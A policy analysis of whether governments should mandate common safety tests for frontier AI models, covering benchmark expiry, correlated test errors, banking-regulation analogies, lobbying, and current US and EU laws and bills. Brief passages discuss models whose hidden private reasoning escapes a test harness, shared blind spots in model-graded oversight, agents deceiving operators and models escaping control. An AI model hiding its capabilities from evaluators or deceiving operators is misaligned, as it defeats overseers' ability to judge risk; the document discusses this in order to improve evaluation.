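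A method that takes fewer resources is to keep some questions in every edition and use them to link the scores, though those questions then have longer to leak. Epoch plans a different method for its Erdős problems, in which it can remove any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the record consistent but leaves fewer problems in the test.

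The earlier example can show how often to revise. Suppose each revision brings the gap back down to 2 but causes a one-time loss of 0.5 from retesting and lost comparisons. If revisions are T years apart, the average yearly surplus is 3 − 1.5T − 0.5/T.

| Time between revisions | Average yearly surplus |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.63 |
| 6 months | 1.25 |
| 1 year | 1.00 |
| 18 months | 0.42 |
| 2 years | −0.25 |

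The best interval between revisions is about seven months. If each revision costs more, the best interval is longer and the surplus is smaller, and above a cost of 1.5 per revision, no schedule makes this mandate worthwhile. A legislature could hardly amend a statute that often, but it could require a common test by law and let a technical agency choose the questions. Labs would then have a strong interest in influencing the agency.

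An expiry date protects against an agency that fails to act. If the rule in the example lapses after one year, the accumulated gain of 1.5 is safe. The date is hard to choose, though. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after about five. A law could instead make a test lapse when an audit finds that too many questions are faulty or have leaked. In either case, only the duty to use those questions should lapse. If the duty to test lapsed as well, labs could release untested models whenever a revision was late.

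Another remedy, suggested by the car test, is to keep checking the official result against what happens in use. The European Environment Agency explains that since 2021 new vehicles have had to carry devices that record their fuel or electricity consumption, and that the Commission must use the data to check that official values remain representative. An AI regulator could keep checking test scores against trials with people and records of misuse. Serious attacks are rare, so misuse records would reveal errors much more slowly than data from millions of car journeys.

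### Labs' own tests expire too

Labs had adopted all the outdated AI tests described here voluntarily, so critics of a mandate can't assume that only mandated tests become outdated.

The mandate's advantage depends on how much faster the mandated test ages than the labs' tests. In the example, the gap might grow by 3 a year because the mandated test loses 4 a year and the labs' tests lose 1. If the labs' tests lost 3, the gap would grow by only 1 a year, and the yearly surplus would last for three years. If both kinds of test aged equally fast, the gap would stay at 2 and the mandate would keep its advantage, though eventually neither kind might measure danger well.

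Labs can usually react faster than regulators when a test becomes outdated. OpenAI dropped each programming test by publishing an article, while a regulator might have to consult, draft and vote. But a lab can also keep using an outdated test because the results suit it, and no one can make it stop.

Labs also have more opportunity to game their own tests. A lab that writes the questions knows the answers, decides how hard to push the model and chooses which results to publish. An independent institute with a large, secret and regularly replaced set of questions could make gaming harder than it is now, and the quality gap might then shrink. The institute would need enough money to keep experts writing new questions, and enough independence to retire a test even when the labs that pass it want to keep it.

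## Shared errors and lost experiments under a single test

Even a new test that nobody has gamed will miss some dangers, and if every lab uses it, they will all miss the same ones. Separate tests miss different dangers, which can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on what happens when only some labs find a danger.

### One test or six

Suppose six labs have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and every test has a one in five chance of missing it. If the labs share a test, it misses the ability in all six models 20% of the time and in none of them the other 80%. If each lab has its own test and the tests' errors are independent, the number of missed models can be anything from zero to six, though the average is 1.2 in both cases.

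If a discovery by one lab warns all the others, six separate tests fail only when all six miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064, compared with 0.2 for the shared test. But if warnings achieve nothing and one undetected model is enough for disaster, separate tests are safe only when all six detect the danger. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 0.74, compared with 0.2 for the shared test.

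*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes two kinds of public good that fit these cases. With a best-shot good, everyone benefits from the largest single contribution, as when one lab's discovery protects them all. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the benefit for everyone, as when each person looks after one link of a chain.

Hirshleifer's theory predicts that people leave more of the contributing to others in best-shot problems than in weakest-link ones. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this with experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Labs may therefore test least where separate tests could help most, because each can hope that another will find the danger. The figure of 0.000064 is based on the assumption that all six labs test properly despite this incentive, and ensuring that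 they do may require a minimum standard for test quality.

Real cases can also fall between Hirshleifer's two problems, which *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats as the ends of a range. Suppose that once any lab finds the danger, each lab that missed it has some chance of heeding the warning and holding its model back.

| Chance that a warned lab holds back | Chance of disaster with six separate tests | Chance of disaster with a shared test |
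|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 20% |
| 50% | 47% | 20% |
| 80% | 22% | 20% |
| 90% | 11% | 20% |
| 100% | 0.0064% | 20% |

Separate tests are safer only if each warned lab holds back more than about 82% of the time. That is a lot to expect of competitors who may not know or trust one another's tests.

The calculation also assumes that all six models are dangerous. If only one is, the chance of missing it is 20% regardless of how the other labs test. Separate tests also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one of the six does so about 26% of the time, and labs that keep getting false warnings may start to ignore warnings.

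Labs don't have to choose between one test and six, because a model can take more than one. Keeping the same miss rate and unrelated errors, the chances of disaster are:

| What each lab runs | If one discovery warns everyone | If one missed model is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Its own test | 0.0064% | 74% |
| A shared test | 20% | 20% |
| A shared test and its own | 0.0013% | 15% |
| Two shared tests | 4% | 4% |

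An additive standard is safer than an exclusive one in both columns. But if one missed model is enough to cause a disaster, adding a second shared test helps more than letting each lab add its own. If the first shared test fails, a second one that works covers all six models, while separate lab tests cover them all only if all six tests work.

### How different the labs' tests really are

The advantage of separate tests in a best-shot problem shrinks quickly if their errors are correlated. Suppose the six tests succeed or fail together half the time and independently the other half. The chance that all six miss the danger rises from 0.000064, the figure for fully independent tests, to about 0.10. If they succeed or fail together only a tenth of the time, the chance is still about 0.02, more than 300 times the figure for independent tests.

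Labs' tests are unlikely to be fully independent. The major labs already share SecureBio's virology test, and evaluators such as AISI examine models from several companies. Staff who change employers presumably take their methods with them. No one seems to have published an estimate of how often different labs' tests for dangerous capabilities miss the same thing.

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same errors, which matters when a lab uses one model to mark another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone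 would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that counting providers can overstate diversity. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin ran simulations based on real data and found substantial shared errors when models had similar algorithms, training data or underlying models.

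Two labs that use different test questions could still share a blind spot if similar AI models marked the answers. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key avoids this. Similarity between models could also make warnings more useful, since a danger that one lab finds may be more likely to exist in its rivals' models.

### How banks came to hold the same assets

Banking regulators have already tried common rules for measuring risk. Under the Basel accords, which central bankers and supervisors first agreed in 1988, banks must hold capital, such as shareholders' money, that can absorb losses. The riskier an asset is under the rules, the more capital a bank needs. *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) gives the amounts that applied before the 2008 financial crisis. For every $1,000, a bank needed $80 of capital against a loan to a company, $40 against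 a mortgage, and $16 against highly rated securities backed by mortgages. The capital required for a $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of these securities.

Romano argues that this led banks around the world to buy the same securities, largely with short-term loans. When more American homeowners defaulted, lenders couldn't tell which securities were sound and stopped renewing the loans. Banks had to sell similar assets at the same time, which pushed prices down further. In her view, a mostly American crisis became global because banks everywhere had followed the same incentive. Part of her evidence is that banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which had no such incentive under Basel.

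Banks might have moved together anyway. Romano acknowledges that managers have reason to copy one another, since investors can't easily blame one manager when every bank does badly, and governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together. The incentive in the United States also came partly from a national rule. The country had not finished adopting the accord that tied capital to credit ratings, but it had introduced a similar rule for securities.

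Romano doesn't think every common rule has this effect. A simple leverage ratio requires the same capital for each dollar of assets, whatever they are, so it gives banks no reason to favour one kind. A common report format likewise doesn't reward any particular kind of model, but a mandated test could. If the test used a harness like ARC Prize's Standard one, which makes models that rely on private reasoning look weaker than they are, every lab would have a reason to build such models, and all of them would be dangerous in the same hidden way.

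How far the banking lesson applies depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Several banks failing at once can do far more damage than the same number failing years apart. The six labs miss an average of 1.2 models with or without a shared test, but with a shared test they sometimes miss all six at once. If missing all six would do far more than six times the harm of missing one, perhaps because several simultaneous attacks would overwhelm hospitals, separate tests are better. The shared test is better if the first missed model would do most of the harm.

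### Permission to depart from the rule

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes keeping the Basel framework but letting countries depart from it. A country would submit its alternative to peer review. If reviewers approved it, regulators would monitor the results and withdraw permission if the alternative increased the risk to the whole financial system. Countries could learn from one another's results, and one mistaken rule would affect fewer banks. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, similarly complained that the latest accord, Basel III, ignored how alike banks had become.

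People who favour harmonisation worry about free-riding. *Extraterritorial Financial Regulation* argues that every country wants a stable financial system, but most would prefer others to pay for it. A country with lax rules can attract risky business while other countries bear much of the cost of a crisis. Ringe's *Regulatory Competition in Global Financial Markets* (2016) describes how American banks moved some derivatives trading to foreign affiliates when rules at home became stricter. GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel* reports a similar concern from Michael Hsu, then a senior American bank regulator, that competition between regulators was growing as memories of 2008 faded.

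Discretion also makes banks harder to compare. The largest banks can use their own models to estimate risk, and Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* points out that their estimates for the same asset vary widely. According to American Banker's *Investors must look beyond banks' capital ratios*, two banks with identical assets and capital could, in extreme cases, report capital ratios of 8% and 12%.

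Ringe cites research backed by the World Bank which found that harmonised capital standards did not make banking more stable between 1998 and 2006, although disclosure requirements helped. This weakens the case for harmonisation, but the research doesn't show that harmonisation caused the financial crisis, because the period studied ended before it.

Basel sets minimum capital requirements, and Ringe notes that Switzerland and the United Kingdom have chosen to require substantially more. Countries that may only be stricter than the minimum can experiment without free-riding. The same restriction would suit AI labs, which could profit from replacing the official test with a more lenient one. A regulator could let a lab drop the official test only after the lab had run both for a time and shown that its own test found more dangers.

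### Experiments that a mandate could displace

Several labs working on tests are also more likely to find a better method than one. Suppose each lab that experiments has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. With six labs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 47%. The chance falls to 27% if the mandated test takes so much staff time that three labs stop experimenting, and to 10% if only a government agency still experiments.

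A lab might also drop a better test it already has. Suppose its evaluators have 20 staff days before a release, the lab's own test takes 15 and the mandated test takes 10. The law may allow both, but the lab has time for only one, so it runs the mandated test and nobody outside sees what its own test would have found.

Finding a better method is a best-shot problem, because every lab can use one lab's discovery. By Hirshleifer's reasoning, labs will probably do too little of this work even without a mandate, since each can wait for the others. A government could offset some of the loss by paying for experiments.

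Some evaluation methods, such as SecureBio's virology test and OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified, have spread between organisations without a law requiring it. But these are prominent successes, and we can't tell from them how many good methods never left the lab that invented them. Voluntary adoption can also spread errors, since every lab that used SWE-bench Verified inherited its faulty tasks.

Romano suggests that regulators run experiments by applying different rules to randomly chosen firms. In 2004 the American securities regulator did this with a restriction on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Relaxing the restriction didn't have the bad effects that company managers had predicted, so the regulator changed the rule. Six labs are too few for a reliable experiment of this kind. However, an evaluator can give the same model two tests, whereas a regulator can't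 put the same bank under two sets of rules at once.

### Lobbying over a single rule

A single standard gives every lab the same rule to lobby over, so one successful campaign could weaken testing everywhere. Yet the labs might lobby less. Friedman and Heinle (2016), in *Lobbying and uniform disclosure regulation*, model two firms whose insiders can divert money at investors' expense. A regulator decides how strictly to police each firm, and the insiders lobby for leniency. An insider's lobbying effort is

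(D/c) × (1 + k)/(1 + 2k),

where D is what the insider could divert, c reflects the cost of lobbying, and k is how costly it is for the regulator to treat the firms differently. With separate rules, k is 0 and the effort is D/c. As k grows and the rules become uniform, the effort falls towards half of that, because each insider leaves some of the lobbying to the other.

The drawback is that different firms get the same treatment. In the example below, one insider could divert 0.4 and the other 0.6, and society loses 1.5 for each unit diverted. Each percentage is the chance that regulation prevents the diversion.

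| Cost of lobbying | Separate rules, less risky firm | Separate rules, riskier firm | Uniform rule, both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (c = 1) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| High (c = 10) | 56% | 84% | 72.5% |

The uniform rule is stricter on both firms when lobbying is cheap. When lobbying is expensive, there is little to prevent, and the rule mainly weakens regulation of the firm that needs it most.

The 2016 model assumes that firms can't form lobbying groups, which doesn't fit frontier AI, where the leading labs already have an industry body. *Influence activities, coalitions, and uniform policies* (Friedman and Heinle, 2019) drops this assumption and models three firms. Under uniform rules, each firm is still tempted to rely on the others' lobbying, but this gives the firms a reason to organise. When a group forms or expands, lobbying rises sharply and regulation weakens. More uniformity can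 therefore reduce or increase lobbying.

Firms also have less reason to rely on one another to lobby if they can win exceptions for themselves. According to Romano, the Basel definition of capital came to include assets prominent on the balance sheets of particular countries' banks, such as deferred tax assets for Japanese banks and mortgage servicing rights for American ones. A lab could similarly lobby for a harness setting that favors its own models, and its rivals would have no reason to help.

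## How much current laws and bills standardise, and what looser rules could achieve

As of early December 2026, none of the main American and European laws on frontier models required labs to run a particular test, so labs had no legally required test to lobby over. Most of these laws left the choice of test to the lab or an outside evaluator, and most bills before Congress would do the same.

### Five degrees of uniformity

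A government that wants labs' evaluations to match can choose among five kinds of rule, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. **Duty to evaluate.** Every lab must test for certain dangers, by any method it can defend.
2. **Common report format.** Labs choose their tests but describe them in the same way.
3. **Presumption of compliance.** The law recognises a standard. A lab that follows it counts as compliant, and any other lab must show that its own method is equivalent.
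4. **Common core.** Every lab runs a few shared tests and adds whatever others it likes.
5. **Exclusive standard.** Every lab uses the official tests and no others count.

The table shows how much of each coordination benefit these rules would probably secure.

| Rule | Comparing models | Repeating fewer tests | Pooling results | Holding back together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to evaluate | Very little | None | Very little | Only if labs trust one another's tests |
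| Common report format | Readers can see why scores differ | Little | Supplies missing settings | Rivals can check an alarm more easily |
| Presumption of compliance | Among labs that follow the standard | Among those labs | Among those labs | Weak if a leading lab opts out |
| Common core | Full, on the shared tests | Some, if governments accept the same core | Full, and helps link other tests | A shared alarm |
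| Exclusive standard | Full | Most | Full | A shared alarm, with no second opinion |

Governments can reduce repetition without a common test by accepting one another's reports. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on outside verifiers, directs a state agency to let labs reuse, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

### Laws that leave the method to the lab

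California's main frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks. They must describe how they approach national and international standards and industry practice, but the law doesn't name a test they must use.

The reasoning behind this appears in Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. Labs hold much of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy had proposed this approach under the name "trust but verify". (One of the Carnegie authors has since joined Anthropic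 and one adviser has joined OpenAI.)

This is a good argument against fixing test content early, because test questions go out of date quickly, but it is a weaker argument against fixing the report format. If a law's purpose is to gather evidence, officials need to be able to combine what they receive, which is harder when five plans each describe their tests differently.

According to Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law is the RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor can confirm that a lab kept its promises, but two labs can pass after promising different things. For example, honest auditors could approve both labs even if one lab's plan counts refusals as failures to answer and the other's counts them as successes.

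The accord that six American companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is looser still. It is voluntary, and although it covers internal controls, a board committee and external auditors, press accounts mention no common test.

### Europe's presumption of compliance

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a standard. Article 55 requires developers to use standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and gives them three ways to show that they comply. A developer can follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and is then presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the developer can rely on an approved code of practice. A developer that does neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

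The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Labs that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art evaluations, but they can choose among methods such as question sets, adversarial testing and trials with people. At that time no harmonised standard covered frontier models, and the standards bodies were still working on rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The Act therefore provides a legal way to set a common method, but the Code doesn't set one. Meta declined to sign the Code, so the alternative route to compliance matters in practice.

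A presumption works rather like a small fine for leaving the common test, because a lab that leaves must prove its own test is equivalent. In the two-lab game, each lab gained m from matching and 2 from using its own test. When m was 1.5, Lab 2 preferred to leave, although this lowered the labs' combined payoff. If proving equivalence reduces Lab 2's payoff from leaving by 1, it gets 1 from leaving and 1.5 from staying, so it stays.

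Unlike an exclusive standard, the presumption lets a lab with a much better test leave:

| Value of Lab 2's own test to it | What Lab 2 does | Combined payoff if it stays | Combined payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stays | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Leaves | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | Leaves | 5 | 6 |

Lab 2 leaves the common standard if its own test is worth 5, and the total rises. It also leaves if the test is worth 3, even though the total falls, because it ignores what Lab 1 loses. A higher cost of proof would keep Lab 2 in the standard, but it could also stop a lab with a very good test from using it, especially a small lab that can't afford the lawyers.

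The regulator also has to decide what "equivalent" means. Article 55 requires the alternative to be adequate, which is a matter of quality. A lab could prove that its biology test finds danger as well as the standard one does without making its scores comparable with other labs'. To keep the coordination benefit, the law would also have to require proof that the scores are comparable, for example by having the lab run both tests on a few older models so that others can link the two scales. The presumption would then resemble the permitted departures Romano proposed for banks, with the added condition that results stay comparable.

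### A classified benchmark for hacking

The one official American benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), required three departments to develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

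Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies and, if it does, can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework, but it didn't release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

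If every lab took part, the government could compare all their models on one test, but the public could not, and labs would learn only what officials chose to share. Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but it also makes the results less useful for getting labs to hold back together, because a lab is unlikely to stop work when it can't see how its rival failed. Labs can also refuse to take part, so some comparisons may be missing.

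In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that nobody outside with the right expertise could catch a mistake. Under the order, the director shares the work of writing the benchmark with other officials but makes the final designation. Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and cleared staff and don't depend on money from the AI labs. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

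This would probably catch some technical errors at modest cost. But the centres Liu names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the labs than of the agency whose benchmark they were checking. An assessor from another department, or from an allied country's AI institute, might find it easier to report that the benchmark was bad.

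Letting the same official set the threshold and apply it is more harmful when the benchmark is secret than when it is public. If the NSA published its method, researchers could repeat the test and dispute the threshold.

### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The American AI Security Act would make the order's voluntary access mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, labs would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether a model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a lab would generally have to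 carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

MeriTalk's account of the bill doesn't mention a test that labs would have to run themselves. The bill could still provide much of the benefit of comparing models. If one agency tests every covered model with its own methods, as AISI does on a small scale with its simulated attack, the results will be comparable while each lab continues to test as it likes. A single government tester therefore resembles a common core of tests, except that the agency does the extra work and labs mainly lose time.

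It is unclear whether the agency could do that work. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 that outside evaluators say they often need, but several labs might submit models in the same month. If the agency misses its deadline, the bill allows the lab to deploy. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He may be right about clearances, but the NSA specialises in codes and computer networks and would also need biologists.

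Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, that would give the main role to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST would set standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide thought national security agencies might be best at testing for weapons risks, while outside groups might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators.

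The principles don't specify how much NIST would standardise. It could write requirements for safeguards and risk management and leave the choice of tests open, or it could specify the tests too. Only specifying the tests would create a common core or an exclusive standard. Cantwell had not published a bill with the principles. She had earlier co-sponsored a proposal for voluntary NIST standards, so she has moved towards mandatory standards, though not necessarily towards a single method.

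Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would require the largest developers to test for serious risks, publish reports on new models and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. On that account, the draft requires testing but leaves the method open. Anthropic has an interest in keeping its choice of tests and in making releases hard to block, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

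### Letting labs choose a regulator

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, a middle option between a government test and a free choice by the lab. The government would set the required level of safety and license private regulators that could achieve it. Labs would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required level.

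The closest bill is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four others on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that they had followed it. Those with at least $10 billion in such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan was good enough.

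A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how they would keep up with new technology, and would receive a licence if its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had recommended adequate fixes and the developer had failed to make them.

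Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports this design because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. The design also gives some protection against the problem described in the section on outdated tests, because one verifier can change its method without waiting for the others.

Letting labs choose among competing verifiers makes fewer pairs of labs comparable than a common test would. Suppose six labs hire three verifiers, with two labs each, and each verifier uses its own method for all its clients. Readers can then compare only three of the 15 possible pairs of labs. With two verifiers and three labs each, they can compare six. They can compare all 15 only if one verifier wins every contract, which would end the competition that was supposed to improve methods.

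Labs might also choose the most lenient verifier, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared. Careless verifiers risk losing their licence, but the government may not find out until something has gone wrong. The bill also gives licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That may persuade cautious experts to become verifiers, but it removes one reason to be thorough.

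Both problems could be reduced by a clause that lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. The Under Secretary could have a second verifier examine a model that the first had already approved. A few such assessments each year would show whether the verifiers agreed and give researchers a way to link the verifiers' methods.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for assessments and could prescribe the format of reports. The text doesn't rule out requiring every verifier to include a particular test. Verifiers could therefore start out competing on methods, and regulation could later add a common core of tests without a new vote in Congress.

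### What California enacted

California considered a stronger regulatory market before passing a much weaker one. Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private regulators for renewable three-year terms. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the Attorney General could not have modified the regulators' plans, and the regulators would have certified developers and withdrawn certification from models that failed. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would also have protected labs in lawsuits over harm from certified models, by having the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

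That reward might have led labs to seek certification without a mandate. It might also have encouraged them to choose a lenient regulator, since every certificate carried the same legal protection. Later drafts dropped the presumption.

Under a mid-2026 version of the bill, a state commission would have written minimum standards for complying with the law and more demanding standards that reflected emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards.

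Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating verification organisations. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers each applicant's expertise and independence. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire a verification organisation. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

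SB 813 as signed creates licensed suppliers but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

Some coordination may still come from the working groups that the agency must convene to help identify standards. These must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Designated verifiers also have to summarise their methods in annual reports to the state, so the state will know if several adopt the same method.

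The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed even the weakened bill. It argued that official designation could favour some methods before the field had matured, and that companies might feel obliged to buy audits because courts could consider them. It wanted California to rely on international standards bodies, one of which has published more than 20 standards on AI. These concerns about lock-in are reasonable, but the group also complained that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers, and the state can't easily judge verifiers more strictly without favouring some methods.

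### One national law is different from one test

Much of the American debate is about a "national standard", which usually means one set of legal duties. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin warned against fifty different state laws at the launch of an earlier draft of the Obernolte and Trahan proposals. Replacing state laws with one federal law would save labs legal work and might spare them similar audits in several states. But if the federal law let each lab choose its own tests, it would not make the labs' results comparable.

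The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the Act is aimed at. Unions and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected to similar language in the earlier draft, and the group's president called state lawmakers a backstop when Congress stalls. Governments can also compare several state laws to learn which duties work, but only if the states differ in ways that produce useful evidence.

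Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That plan now looks doubtful. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and might proceed without Obernolte. Under that version, the federal law would set a minimum, and stricter states could add their own tests.

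Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Cantwell is a likely chair of the Commerce Committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that both parties support mandatory rules for frontier developers, but that divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain. It also lists Senator Mark Warner's proposal for a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

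| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | What it makes uniform | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Enacted | Duties to plan and disclose, with audits in Illinois | The lab |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | A duty to evaluate, with a presumption for recognised standards | The lab, within the Code if it signs |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary for labs | One classified cyber benchmark and threshold | The government |
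| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors | No common test reported |
| SB 813 | Enacted, criteria due by 2028 | Criteria for designating verifiers | The verifier |
| FRONTIER Act | In the House, under revision | Minimum requirements, possibly report formats | The lab and its verifier |
| American AI Security Act | Before House committees | Government review before release | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules |
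| Cantwell's principles | No bill text | NIST standards and continuous testing | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with Congress | A duty to test, with outside review | The lab and its evaluators |

### How much of the gain a looser rule must secure

A looser rule doesn't have to match the whole gain of an exclusive standard, because it costs less. Suppose the exclusive standard secures a gain of G at a cost of X, and the looser rule secures a share r of that gain at a cost of L. The looser rule is better if

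r > 1 − (X − L)/G.

In the model with six labs in groups of 3, 2 and 1, the exclusive standard caused a loss of 18, compared with 9 for an additive standard, which amounts to a common core, and 6 for a report format with no quality gap. The mandate added 11 matching pairs of labs. The table shows the share of that gain each looser rule must secure to beat the exclusive standard.

| Value of each match | Common core must secure | Report format must secure |
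|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |

The more valuable the matches are, the harder it is for a looser rule to be the better choice, and whether it can be differs for each layer of a standard. A common core can probably reach these shares where comparison is the main aim, because labs that run the same test produce comparable scores whatever other tests they run. A report format would struggle to reach 78%, or perhaps even 45%, if the aim is to rank models.

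A common vocabulary may develop with little compulsion. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic's draft uses the same figures. Baker Botts says the draft borrows language from California law. Drafters have an incentive to copy definitions that labs already know, so shared terms can spread from one law to another.

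Report format is the area where a firm rule has the least downside. Many published results omit settings, so a general duty to publish isn't enough. The FRONTIER Act would require machine-readable reports on new models, which would save researchers much of the work of collecting them. It would also let labs remove trade secrets and security details if they explained why. A good format would therefore have to specify which facts a lab can never leave out of the version it sends to officials, such as the number of attempts and how it treated refusals.

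**Test procedure** suits a presumption of compliance. Most labs could follow a recognised procedure, and a lab whose model performed badly in the official harness could use another if it ran both on some models and published the difference. This would keep most results comparable without assuming that one harness is fair to every model. The regulator would need staff who could quickly judge labs' claims about alternative harnesses.

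For **test content**, a duty to evaluate provides almost none of the benefit of comparing results. A common core of tests or a single government tester would provide it. The government tester can more easily keep its questions from the labs and can change them without every lab having to retrain its staff, but outsiders have to trust its results. An exclusive standard would add little to either option except to save labour by dropping tests that might have found something.

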